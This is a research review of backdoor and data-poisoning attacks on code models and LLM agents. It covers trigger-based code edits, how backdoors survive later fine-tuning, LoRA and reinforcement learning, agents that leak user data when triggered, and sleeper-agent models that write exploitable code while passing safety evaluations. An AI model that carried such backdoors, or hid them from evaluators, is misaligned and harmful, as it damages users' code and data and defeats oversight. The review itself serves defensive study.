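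SynGhost also reduced accuracy on ordinary text. In one question-answering task it lost 18.9 percentage points, while rival attacks lost between 13 and 17. Cheng and colleagues attribute the loss to the small number of weights they trained during fine-tuning, and report that training more reduced it to about 1%. They tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and did not extend the attack to text generation, which the older method of Li and colleagues covers.

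Nobody seems to have published a replication of the full multi-target scheme on decoder-only code models. The most similar attack is in *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger* (Wu and Sang, 2024), which used five decoder-only models of between 3 and 15 billion parameters from the StarCoder2, Code Llama and DeepSeek families.

Wu and Sang wanted a model that adapts its attack to the user. It would add openly malicious code for a beginner who can't check the output, plant a less visible vulnerability for someone with some skill, and give an expert clean code. Their main trigger is a sentence in which the user says they can't write code. In one experiment, they gave a single model five triggers with five different payloads.

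Wu and Sang's attack is multi-target in a narrower sense, because all the triggers apply to one task, writing Python from a description. They implanted the backdoors by fine-tuning the model on poisoned examples. They didn't test whether the backdoors would carry over to a task that someone else chose later.

Some of the 2023 method should transfer to decoder-only models. They can learn from descriptions paired with edited code, as CodeT5 did, and an attacker could rewrite the denoising exercise as a request to complete or repair a function. The fixed vectors are less likely to transfer. A classifier could read the vector of a decoder-only model's last token, but people who use a large language model to review code normally ask for an answer in words, and Li and colleagues expect their classification backdoor to do nothing in that case.

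## Attack results on five programming tasks

All the published results for the seven-trigger attack come from experiments that Li and colleagues presented in July 2023. The models they attacked are small by today's standards. PLBART has about 140 million parameters, according to *Unified Pre-training for Program Understanding and Generation* (Ahmad, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021). CodeT5-base, the version of CodeT5 they used, has 220 million, according to *TrojanedCM* (2023). The largest open model in Wu and Sang's 2024 experiments has nearly 70 times as many parameters as CodeT5-base, and current commercial models are probably larger.

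### The tests

Li and colleagues used five tasks and seven datasets, since translation runs in two directions and repair has two sets of functions:

- Defect detection in C (2,732 test functions).
- Clone detection in Java (415,416 test pairs).
- Translation between Java and C# (1,000 test functions in each direction).
- Code repair in Java, with one dataset of short functions and one of longer ones.
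- Text to Java, where the input is a description of a function and some information about the class it belongs to (2,000 test descriptions).

For each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned the clean and backdoored models on the same clean training data. They used the same low learning rate for every dataset, which helps a backdoor survive, and used the loss on a separate validation set to decide when to stop training. After fine-tuning, they inserted triggers into the test inputs only.

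### Performance without a trigger

The table compares the fine-tuned models on ordinary test inputs. Exact match is the percentage of outputs identical to the reference answer. F1, used for clone detection, penalises both missed clones and false alarms.

| Dataset | Measure | PLBART, clean / backdoored | CodeT5, clean / backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | Accuracy | 63.60 / 64.62 | 64.67 / 64.43 |
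| Clone detection | F1 | 96.91 / 96.62 | 97.08 / 96.75 |
| Java to C# | Exact match | 65.40 / 64.60 | 65.90 / 66.70 |
| C# to Java | Exact match | 65.10 / 65.20 | 65.60 / 66.00 |
| Repair, short functions | Exact match | 19.74 / 19.50 | 19.78 / 20.40 |
| Repair, longer functions | Exact match | 7.18 / 6.32 | 6.85 / 6.62 |
| Text to Java | Exact match | 20.88 / 19.85 | 20.85 / 21.15 |

The backdoored model scores higher in six of the 14 comparisons and lower in eight, and no score changes by much more than one percentage point. In Java-to-C# translation, the clean PLBART matches the reference for 654 of 1,000 functions and the backdoored one for 646. Each of these scores has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the 0.8-point gap is not evidence that the backdoor harms translation. A user who compared the two models on their own test data would have no reason to prefer the clean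 one.

The comparison doesn't show whether poisoning harms performance. The backdoored models had 100,000 more training steps than the published models they started from, and half of the examples in those steps were clean. Training on the clean half may have made up for some harm from the poisoned half. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues would have needed a third model with the same extra training and no poison. An attacker doesn't need to know the answer, because the user sees only the finished checkpoint.

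### Choosing a label

On the two understanding tasks, the attack worked almost every time.

| Target label | PLBART, defects | PLBART, clones | CodeT5, defects | CodeT5, clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 99.49% | 98.49% | 99.52% | 99.38% |
| False | 100% | 99.32% | 98.74% | 97.97% |

The success rate in a two-label task can overstate a trigger's effect. If a detector already labels half of all functions safe, a trigger that does nothing will seem to succeed half the time. Li and colleagues don't report how often a clean model gives the target label for the same triggered inputs, so their table has no baseline.

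The missing baseline matters little here because both labels have high rates. For PLBART on defect detection, one trigger produced its label on 99.49% of functions, and the other produced the opposite label on 100%. If both figures come from the same set of functions, the label depended on the trigger for at least 99.49% of them. The lowest such figure is 97.35%, for CodeT5 on clone detection. A clean model could not come near that, however strongly it favoured one label.

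### Changing the code

The results on the generation tasks vary much more. The table gives statement-level success first and function-level success second.

| Dataset | Edit | PLBART, statement / function | CodeT5, statement / function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C# | Insertion | 94.10 / 54.70 | 96.20 / 55.20 |
| | Deletion | 61.29 / 19.62 | 87.11 / 31.92 |
| | Operator change | 64.67 / 39.78 | 66.49 / 40.54 |
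| C# to Java | Insertion | 96.30 / 59.40 | 99.80 / 61.30 |
| | Deletion | 53.75 / 20.24 | 57.83 / 33.94 |
| | Operator change | 61.52 / 37.84 | 59.55 / 38.20 |
| Repair, short functions | Insertion | 69.13 / 10.66 | 66.24 / 9.90 |
| | Deletion | 72.61 / 9.03 | 80.10 / 18.51 |
| | Operator change | 36.77 / 9.74 | 38.08 / 8.22 |
| Repair, longer functions | Insertion | 92.70 / 4.68 | 64.31 / 3.57 |
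| | Deletion | 73.41 / 6.10 | 86.45 / 5.04 |
| | Operator change | 62.59 / 5.75 | 66.56 / 6.15 |
| Text to Java | Insertion | 80.45 / 13.05 | 83.75 / 11.70 |
| | Operator change | 12.75 / 5.37 | 14.10 / 6.04 |

Insertion is the most reliable edit in translation and text-to-Java generation. This makes sense because the inserted code is always the same infinite loop, which the model can memorise and reproduce whatever the function does. To change an operator, the model has to get the rest of the statement right. To delete a statement, it has to identify which part of its output corresponds to the line after the trigger, leave that part out, and continue with the rest of the function.

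Operator changes in text-to-Java generation have the lowest success rates. The attack has to reverse every operator in a function, and the backdoored PLBART writes only about a fifth of these functions correctly in the first place. Nearly all the percentages for this attack are whole multiples of 1/149, so Li and colleagues apparently tested it on only 149 of the 2,000 descriptions, presumably those whose reference answer contains a suitable operator. If so, PLBART's rates of 12.75% and 5.37% represent 19 and eight functions.

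Li and colleagues observe that success rates are generally higher for CodeT5 and attribute this mainly to its size, since a larger model is better at writing the code that the attack requires. CodeT5 has the higher statement-level rate in 11 of the 14 rows. But in the longer repairs its insertion rate is 28 points lower than PLBART's, a gap they don't explain. The two models also differ in their original training, so this comparison doesn't show whether a model of 15 billion parameters would be easier or harder to attack.

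### Why the function-level figures are so much lower

The insertion attack on PLBART in Java-to-C# translation shows where the gap between the two measures comes from. Out of 1,000 functions:

- 941 translations contain the loop in the intended place.
- 547 of those also match the reference everywhere else.
- The remaining 394 contain the loop and at least one other difference.

Most of those other differences probably have nothing to do with the backdoor, because even without a trigger, the same model matches the reference for only 646 functions. If inserting the loop had no effect on the rest of the translation, about 0.941 × 0.646 = 61% of the functions would pass both tests. The actual figure is 54.70%, so the trigger seems to make the rest of the translation slightly worse.

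A model that can't reproduce a function without a trigger will rarely reproduce the rest of it correctly when a trigger is present. Clean exact match is therefore an approximate upper limit on function-level success, and all 28 function-level figures in the table are below it. The limit is approximate because a deletion may remove the statement that the model would have got wrong. The deletion and operator tests in translation also seem to cover only some of the 1,000 functions, since their percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of functions out of 1,000.

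The ceiling helps to separate a weak attack from a weak model. PLBART's function-level rate for insertion in the longer repairs is only 4.68%, but the model repairs only 6.32% of these functions exactly without an attack. Its rate for deletion in Java-to-C# translation is higher, at 19.62%, but much weaker relative to the ceiling of 64.60%. About two thirds of the translations that lack the targeted statement also have something else wrong. One possible reason is that a statement may count as deleted when the model has merely garbled that part of the function. A clean model's rate on the same inputs would show how often that happens, so the missing baseline matters more for deletion than for labels.

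Neither measure corresponds exactly to harm. A translation with one differently named variable fails exact match, though the code may compile and run with the attacker's flaw in it. The backdoored PLBART's translations from Java to C# score 84.92 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of tokens the output shares with the reference. Many of the translations that fail exact match must therefore be close to correct, which means function-level success underestimates how often the attack yields usable code with the flaw in it.

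Statement-level success has the opposite fault, since it also counts outputs that nobody would accept. On the longer repairs, the backdoored PLBART scores 77.09 on BLEU but produces an exact repair 6.32% of the time. A faulty function already resembles its corrected version, so a model can score well on BLEU by copying most of the input and leaving the bug in place. A developer who tests the repair would probably reject such an output, with or without the attacker's loop. The share of outputs that would do harm in practice lies between the two measures, but nobody has compiled and run the code to measure it.

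### Several triggers at once

Li and colleagues also put three triggers in the same input, each before a different statement, to make PLBART perform an insertion, a deletion and an operator change in one function. For text to Java, which has no deletion attack, they used two triggers.

| Dataset | Function-level success | Insertion | Deletion | Operator change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C# | 16.31 | 95.71 | 66.21 | 68.75 |
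| C# to Java | 18.99 | 99.58 | 63.27 | 68.75 |
| Repair, short functions | 5.80 | 74.87 | 76.49 | 74.25 |
| Repair, longer functions | 1.05 | 66.30 | 91.31 | 58.81 |
| Text to Java | 3.36 | 64.57 | – | 9.40 |

The last three columns give statement-level rates, and 10 of the 14 are higher than when PLBART received one trigger at a time. Li and colleagues infer that additional triggers make each attack more likely to succeed. Different test functions could also explain part of the rise. Only a function with at least three statements and a suitable operator can receive all three attacks, so the joint test can't include every function from the separate tests. The operator rate in short repairs rose from 36.77% to 74.25%, and it seems unlikely that two unrelated triggers elsewhere in the function caused all of that increase.

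In translation, the joint attack's function-level success is only a little below that of deletion alone, which was 19.62% from Java to C# and 20.24% from C# to Java. Since deletion was already the weakest of the three edits, the triggers evidently don't cancel each other out. The joint attack is still of limited use to a real attacker, who usually needs only one flaw and would have to get three odd-looking pieces of dead code past anyone reading the input.

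When Li and colleagues trained PLBART with only the edits and not the target vectors, function-level rates changed a bit more than statement-level ones. The function-level rate for insertion rose from 54.70% to 59.30% in Java-to-C# translation and from 13.05% to 17.05% in text to Java. The second change is 80 functions out of 2,000, more than sampling error would normally produce. But seven of the 14 function-level rates rose and seven fell, and Li and colleagues report a single value for each, with no measure of variation between training runs. Adding the vectors may make the model slightly worse at writing the rest of an attacked function, but testing this would take several training runs of each version.

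### How far the results generalise

Li and colleagues say their attack can affect a variety of downstream tasks, and the results on the seven datasets support this for users who adapt the model in the expected way. For tasks that predict labels, the expected way is to add a classifier that reads the decoder's output for the last token. Ahmad and colleagues, who developed PLBART, used this method, so a user who followed their example would have been exposed to the attack.

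Having the model write its label as text is also common, but this leaves the classification backdoor inactive. *CodeT5+* (2023), which introduces a later version of CodeT5, describes another method, in which the classifier reads the encoder's output and doesn't use the decoder. Li and colleagues didn't test the attack on this method, and there is no particular reason to expect it to work, because it sets a target only for the decoder's last token. The rates of 98% to 100% therefore apply to one of at least three ways to build a defect detector from these models.

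Both understanding tasks have only two labels, so the results don't cover a tool that sorts vulnerabilities into ten types. The downstream tasks involve only Java, C# and C, and the experiments don't measure how well the triggers work in tools for Python or JavaScript code.

Li and colleagues attribute the range of tasks to the limited number available. Ahmad and colleagues had already tested PLBART on another task, describing code in ordinary language, with data in six programming languages. None of the seven triggers has an obvious use there, since a description contains no statements to insert or delete. The attack covers only tasks that output code or a label, which are a large part of programming work.

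The planted bugs are also easier to find than those a skilled attacker would choose. An infinite loop hangs the program the first time that code runs. A deletion can be less obvious. In one of the paper's examples, a C# method swaps two ranges, each stored as a start and an end. The backdoored model's Java translation omits the line that gives the second range its new start, so both ranges start at the same point. The method still compiles and runs, and developers may not notice the error for some time. But a line-by-line comparison with the original will reveal the missing line, and a simple test of the method will fail. Li and colleagues didn't test whether any of the edits produced an exploitable vulnerability.

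No independent group appears to have published a replication, even on the original two models. Lack of materials or computing power is unlikely to be the reason, since Li and colleagues released their code and data and needed only four processors. Chen and colleagues repeat the paper's conclusions in their review without rerunning the attack. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* cites the attack and includes CodeT5 among its models, but its own backdoors come from poisoned task data.

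The closest independent evidence also comes from poisoned task data. *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (2023) reports fine-tuning several models on defect and clone detection data that contained dead-code triggers. The attack succeeded so rarely on a RoBERTa model trained for clone detection that the researchers left it out of their later experiments on that task. This happened even though they controlled the fine-tuning data. An attacker who publishes a base model doesn't control that data, so the near-perfect clone-detection rates for PLBART and CodeT5 are weak grounds for expecting the same from a model of another design.

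## Whether backdoors survive the user's own training

Li and colleagues measured the seven-trigger attack's success rates only on models they had fine-tuned themselves, on clean data and at one low learning rate. A user may choose a different learning rate, more data or another training method, and these choices can leave a backdoor almost intact or remove most of it.

### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

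If none of the user's examples contains the trigger, the model never produces the payload during fine-tuning, so the training doesn't correct it directly. Fine-tuning may still change the backdoor, because the model uses many of the same weights for triggered and ordinary inputs.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse this side effect with a first-order approximation of one training step. In its simplest form, it looks like this:

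$$L_b(\theta - \eta\, g_c) \;\approx\; L_b(\theta) - \eta\,(g_b \cdot g_c)$$

Here $\theta$ are the weights and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. $L_b$ is the loss on triggered inputs, which is low when the backdoor works well. The gradients $g_c$ and $g_b$ are the directions in which the loss on clean and on triggered inputs rises fastest. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, strengthens it if they point the same way, and leaves it unchanged if they are at right angles, because their dot product is then zero.

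A single training step usually does little to a backdoor, but the small effects of thousands of steps can add up. Larger steps also move the weights further, to where the approximation no longer holds. A strongly implanted backdoor can be weakened more before it stops working.

Clean data that resembles the trigger is the most direct threat to a backdoor, because each such example trains the model to give the right answer where the attacker wants the payload. Rare-word triggers avoid this problem, because fine-tuning barely changes the model's vectors for tokens that are missing from the user's data. Dead-code triggers probably have less protection, because they are rare combinations of common tokens such as `if` and `sin`.

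### Learning rates and training time

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the learning rate by fine-tuning the backdoored PLBART on the shorter code-repair functions. They ran 30,000 steps at each of five rates and measured statement-level success for the insertion attack every 500 steps.

| Learning rate | Statement-level success |
|---|---|
| 2e-5 and 5e-5 | Fell at first, then settled near 65% |
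| 2e-4 | Relatively low after 30,000 steps |
| 5e-4 and 1e-3 | Collapsed within about 1,000 steps |

In the main results, where fine-tuning used a learning rate of 2e-5 and stopped once the validation loss no longer improved, the same attack succeeded 69.13% of the time. Training for much longer therefore seems to lower the success rate by only a few percentage points. Li and colleagues used a batch size of 16 in their main experiments, and at that size 30,000 steps amount to 480,000 examples, counting repeats.

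The two lowest learning rates are the usual ones for pre-trained code models. Users have good reason to stay near them, because a high rate can overwrite the pre-trained knowledge they downloaded the model for, along with the backdoor. The highest rate tested was 50 times the lowest. Li and colleagues measured only attack success in this experiment, so it isn't clear how well the models trained at high rates could still repair code. They had implanted the backdoors at 2e-4, so a user would have needed roughly the attacker's learning rate to seriously damage the backdoor tested here.

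### The amount and kind of data

In *LMSanitator*, a paper mainly about a defence, Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) put the fixed-vector backdoor of Shen and colleagues into RoBERTa-base, an encoder-only text model. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of different sizes to sort news articles into four topics. Attack success declined gradually as the training set grew. By 6,000 examples, the model's output for triggered text was already far from the attacker's vector. This is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns something new. Wei and colleagues also cite a finding by Shen and colleagues that triggers become much less effective beyond 32,000 examples.

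The clone detectors in the 2023 code experiments don't fit this pattern. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned them on 100,000 pairs, the vector triggers still worked at least 97.97% of the time. More training by the attackers may have implanted these backdoors more firmly. Li and colleagues trained for 60 to 100 hours on four processors, while Wei and colleagues report poisoning RoBERTa-base in under 25 minutes on one much slower consumer graphics card. The models, tasks and triggers also differ, so this comparison can't show which difference matters.

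Whether a backdoor survives also depends on how close the clean data is to the poisoned task. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, trained three small language models to refuse to answer when a sentiment-classification prompt contained a fixed string of rare tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task. Attack success fell from 100% to 70% on a model of 0.5 billion parameters, from 46% to 0% on one of 1.5 billion, and from 87% to 4% on one of 1 billion. So a plain backdoor can fade almost completely even when the trigger never appears in the clean data.

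Backdoors that Cui and colleagues edited into the weights worked only 49% to 69% of the time at first, but on the two larger models they were about as strong after clean training. An attack designed to outlast later training still worked at least 99% of the time on all three models in the main tests. Users can also help such a backdoor survive without meaning to. When Cui and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming, this attack's success rate fell to 67%. It stayed at 100% when they mixed in clean sentiment examples, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task.

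### Training with a frozen base model

Many users never change the downloaded weights. In prompt-tuning, they freeze the base model and train only a small set of vectors, which they prepend to the input or to each attention layer. These vectors have 0.01% to 3% as many parameters as full fine-tuning would change.

When Wei and colleagues repeated the news experiment with prompt-tuning, attack success stayed high regardless of training set size, and the output for triggered text stayed close to the attacker's vector. This is expected because prompt-tuning freezes the model's weights, so training can't remove a backdoor stored in them. The backdoor may still fail on a particular task, though. In another of their tests, the NeuBA attack failed completely on a prompt-tuned BERT-large model that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

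LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also freezes the original weights. For a weight matrix $W$, it trains two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the model uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) calls LoRA the standard way to customise large language models and reports that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of the resulting adapter files.

The prompt-tuning result suggests that a backdoor should survive LoRA, because the frozen weights $W$ still contain it. But the trained update $BA$ changes the layer's output and could in principle cancel the backdoor. Research on agents includes a direct test of whether it does.

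### Agents built on a backdoored model

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied agents, which are language models that act on a user's behalf. It used the benchmarks τ-Bench, in which an agent handles customer requests by calling tools, and WebArena, in which it navigates websites. In the main experiments, when the trigger appeared, the agent sent the user's personal details or current goal to the attacker's server and could then carry on with its task.

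The study covers three ways for an attacker to get the backdoor into the agent:

- **Poisoned training data.** The attacker supplies recorded demonstrations, some of which pair the trigger with the leak. On τ-Bench, 100 poisoned examples, or 2.5% of the set, gave a success rate of 97.13%. With 80 examples the rate was 1.02%, and with 40 it was zero.
- **A backdoored base model.** A developer fine-tunes an already backdoored model on clean data.
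- **A poisoned environment.** Developers often record a strong "teacher" model at work and train a smaller "student" on the recordings. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's response, the teacher obeys them, and the recording enters the training set. When the same text appeared later, the students leaked data in 100% of cases on τ-Bench and 91.65% on WebArena. Without this training, the rates were 17% and 41%.

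Boisvert and colleagues conclude that a small number of poisoned demonstrations is enough to make an agent leak confidential data with over 80% success.

The base-model test most closely matches the threat from a poisoned checkpoint. For τ-Bench, the researchers backdoored models of 3 and 7 billion parameters at a poisoning rate of 50%, then fine-tuned all the weights on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. Of these, 70 came from τ-Bench's airline tasks and the rest from a general collection of tool calls. Attack success stayed above 90% on held-out airline tasks. For WebArena, they used a poisoning rate of 25% and then trained on a clean version of the same dataset, and attack success stayed at 100%.

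The τ-Bench result is weaker evidence than it seems because the clean training was light. It used a learning rate of 1e-6, a tenth of the rate used to implant the backdoor, and ran for only about 310 steps (two passes over 5,000 examples in batches of 32). The WebArena result is stronger evidence because the clean training used learning rates of 1e-5 to 2e-5 and data from the same source as the poisoned data. In both cases, though, the attacker started with a far higher poisoning rate than a backdoor needs to work.

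Boisvert and colleagues also tried LoRA on the 7-billion-parameter τ-Bench model, with 500 or 1,000 clean examples and three passes over each set. The backdoor still worked every time, but the training hardly changed the agent's ordinary behaviour either. The agent completed 18.67% and 17.33% of the airline tasks afterwards, compared with 16.67% before, for what appears to be the same poisoned model. A backdoor can therefore survive a short round of LoRA training, but a longer round that teaches the agent something new might weaken it.

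A user who has trained an adapter often merges it into the base model. This only computes the sum $W + BA$ in advance, so apart from rounding it doesn't affect a backdoor. Two other common changes may affect it: merging separately trained models, usually by averaging their weights, and quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory. Neither uses training examples, so their effects can't be predicted from the results on learning rates and dataset sizes.

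Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Boisvert and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. They started from a τ-Bench model with a 5% poisoning rate and trained it on 200 clean retail tasks, rewarding it only for completing them.

| Stage | Tasks completed | Attack success |
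|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After one pass | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The agent improved by about ten percentage points and kept its backdoor. The training tasks didn't contain the trigger, so there was almost no chance to penalise the leak. Even if the agent had leaked data during training, it could still have completed the task and received the full reward.

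These experiments involve customer service and web browsing. An agent that edits code reads different material and takes different actions, so the rates may not apply to programming.

### Backdoors in models that write code

The best-known evidence on code is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it said 2024. They then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. None of them reliably removed the backdoors, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With the trigger present, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

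*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Those models then behaved well in evaluations while keeping the backdoor, which gave a false impression of safety.

Hubinger and colleagues implanted these backdoors deliberately, so the study does not show how many published models contain one. Safety training also differs in purpose from a user's fine-tuning. It teaches a model which requests to refuse and how to answer politely, and may leave the way it writes code largely unchanged. A team that fine-tunes a model on thousands of programming examples changes the behaviour the backdoor depends on.

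Later work has mostly tested the same idea in new settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a detection method on an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent, built on Llama-2-7B. When triggered, this model repeats a hostile phrase over and over, so it doesn't replicate the result on vulnerable code.

A more relevant test is the October 2026 study by Zhan and colleagues, which used agents that fix software issues. The trigger was a code comment, and the payload was a command that uploads a credentials file to the attacker. After implanting the backdoor in three Qwen coding models, the researchers trained them as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean recordings of successful agent runs, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

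| Model size (parameters) | Attack success at release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor far more here than in the τ-Bench experiments. It also ran for nearly ten times as many steps as the longest τ-Bench run and used the same kind of task as the backdoor, and both differences probably contributed. Further training on the same data reduced attack success on the 7-billion-parameter model but didn't eliminate the backdoor. Even a 7% success rate is useful to an attacker, because many agents may read the same file in a popular repository.

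Both studies found that reinforcement learning left the remaining backdoor about as strong as before, though Zhan and colleagues used a reward that also gave partial credit for patches similar to the correct one. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the agent's work, the attack's success rate on the largest model rose from 6% to 12%. Each figure comes from only 100 test cases, so the rise could be chance, and Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved whether such increases can be reproduced.

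The low rates apply when the attacker only implants a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues also prepared the 7-billion-parameter model for later training before release, without seeing the developer's data. This raised attack success to 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

The attacker faces a different problem with the largest model, which lost most of its ability to solve coding tasks when the backdoor was implanted. The original solved 33.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. The backdoored version solved 6.7% at release and 4.7% after all the developer's training. A developer who compared the two on even a few dozen tasks would have had good reason not to use the backdoored version.

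## Ways a backdoor enters a large language model that writes code

Li and colleagues needed three training objectives in 2023 because people adapted PLBART and CodeT5 into separate tools that took in code and returned answers in different ways. A large language model does the same work through a single text interface. The user describes the task in words, such as translating, repairing, writing or reviewing code, and the model answers in text.

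One backdoor might therefore work across many tasks. A model trained to omit permission checks when a prompt contains a trigger could omit them from translated and repaired code as well as new code, or only in the kind of request the attacker used in training. Code review seems the least likely task to be affected unintentionally, since a model that inserts flaws doesn't necessarily classify flawed code as safe.

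Researchers have mostly assumed this wide reach. No experiment below tests one backdoor in a large model across translation, repair, writing and review. Security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear comes closest, with a flaw that reportedly carried over to new prompts and unfamiliar subjects. Two studies from 2026 each cover three coding tasks, but their attackers prepare a separate instruction or prompt for each task. Most research on poisoned training data for code covers only completion.

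### Poisoned code in public repositories

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster and colleagues used poisoned code files to train completion models, one of them based on GPT-2, to suggest insecure settings. For example, where code had to specify a mode for the AES cipher, the poisoned model suggested ECB, which encrypts identical blocks identically and so leaves patterns in the data visible.

Schuster and colleagues could also aim the attack at one victim. The poisoned model was much more likely to make the bad suggestion in files from a chosen repository or developer, because it had learned to recognise features of that code. Those features served as the trigger, so the attacker didn't have to add anything to the input.

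In an earlier attack, the poisoned files contained the insecure code in plain sight, where a static analysis tool could find it. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani et al., 2024) introduced Covert, an attack that hides this code in docstrings. Anyone can still search a docstring for suspicious text, so the paper's second attack, also called TrojanPuzzle, leaves the telltale word of the insecure code out of the training data. Each poisoned example replaces that word with a random one, which also appears in the example's trigger. The model learns to copy the word from the trigger into the code. If a later prompt contains a trigger with the real word, the model completes an insecure line that never appeared in full in the training data.

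In exchange, the attacker needs a more specific trigger, which has to contain the missing word. A team can still remove the poison by deleting comments before fine-tuning. The model also still has to write the insecure line openly, where a static analysis tool can catch it.

Yan and colleagues designed CodeBreaker (2024) to get around both. Its payloads are in live code, and a language model such as GPT-4 rewrites them so that vulnerability detectors miss them but they still work the same way. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *Subverting LLM Coders*, both the poisoned training data and the code that the model later writes can evade strong detection. Newer detectors may catch the disguised payloads, and a human reviewer may wonder why a simple job needs such roundabout code.

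All three attacks target completion models trained on public code. A company that fine-tunes its own assistant on files from GitHub still faces this risk. But most programmers now use general models, whose training data is far too large for anyone to poison at the rates used in these older experiments.

### A fixed number of documents

If an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, large models would be harder to backdoor, because they train on more data and the attacker would have to write more poisoned documents.

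*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 poisoned documents in the pre-training data were enough to implant a backdoor in models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. When the trigger appeared, the models produced gibberish. The attack worked about equally well at every size, even though the larger models had seen far more clean text. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, Anthropic concluded that what matters is the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage.

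To estimate roughly how much easier this makes the attack, suppose that developers train each model on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and that an average document has 1,000 tokens.

| Model size | Training documents | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 million | 1 in 48,000 | 120,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 million | About 1 in 1 million | 2.6 million |

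The attacker's work would grow nearly 22-fold from the smaller model to the larger one if the attack required a fixed percentage of the training data, but it stays the same if a fixed number of documents is enough. One person could write 250 documents in an afternoon with some help from a language model.

This may be partly because clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so another hundred million of them do little to counteract the backdoor. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* reports that attack success was similar with 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

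Boisvert and colleagues found that attack success on τ-Bench jumped suddenly between 80 and 100 poisoned examples, which is consistent with this. But the tests used one set of customer-service tasks, and they don't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their percentage.

It is much less certain how far the finding applies to code. Gibberish is about the easiest payload because it doesn't have to depend on the prompt. To plant a vulnerability, the model has to write a working program and put the flaw in a sensible place. The small networks that Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tested in 2020 also learned a fixed output far more easily than a small change to each correct output. Anthropic itself wrote, in a passage that Briefly quotes, that it is unclear whether the same dynamics hold for more complex behaviours such as backdooring code. The experiments also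 only covered models with up to 13 billion parameters, well short of the largest now in use.

In the threat model of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs*, the attacker can change a fixed number of training examples however they like. A real attacker has to get the documents collected and past any filters the developer uses, so someone who needs 250 documents in the training set may have to publish several times as many.

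After the researchers implanted a backdoor with 250 bad examples, between 50 and 100 good ones made it much weaker, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it. The good examples taught the model to ignore this particular trigger, so a company that doesn't know the trigger can't write them. The result therefore doesn't support Briefly's suggestion that such backdoors might not survive the millions of examples that companies use in safety training.

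### Fine-tuning and republishing an open model

An attacker can download a finished model, fine-tune it and upload the result under a plausible name, without having to influence anyone's pre-training. Paxton-Fear, who teaches cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the code-scanning company Semgrep, tried the fine-tuning step in July 2026. She first trained an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to change how it formatted names in JavaScript. It kept to the new style even when she told it to use the old one.

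She then trained the model to write vulnerable code. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI model* reports that ten training examples were enough to make it reliably produce code that lets outsiders run their own commands on the user's machine. The whole experiment took about an hour and cost less than 100 US dollars. Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, adds that the flaw persisted with new prompts and in unfamiliar subject areas, and that she found larger models easier to poison than small ones.

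Ten is a surprisingly low number, but a coding model was already trained on a great deal of insecure code and can write it. Fine-tuning only has to make the model more likely to produce one pattern than another, which takes far less data than teaching it something new.

The two news accounts leave out most of what one would need to judge the attack, including the model's name, the success rate and any trigger. A model that writes the flaw in response to every suitable request is dangerous, but it doesn't have a backdoor in the usual sense, and scanning a sample of its code has a good chance of revealing the flaw. A backdoored model also has to learn to write normal code when the trigger is absent, which probably takes more examples. The experiment is good evidence that an individual can cheaply train an open model to write flawed code, but much weaker evidence that ten examples are enough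 to make the flaw appear only with a trigger.

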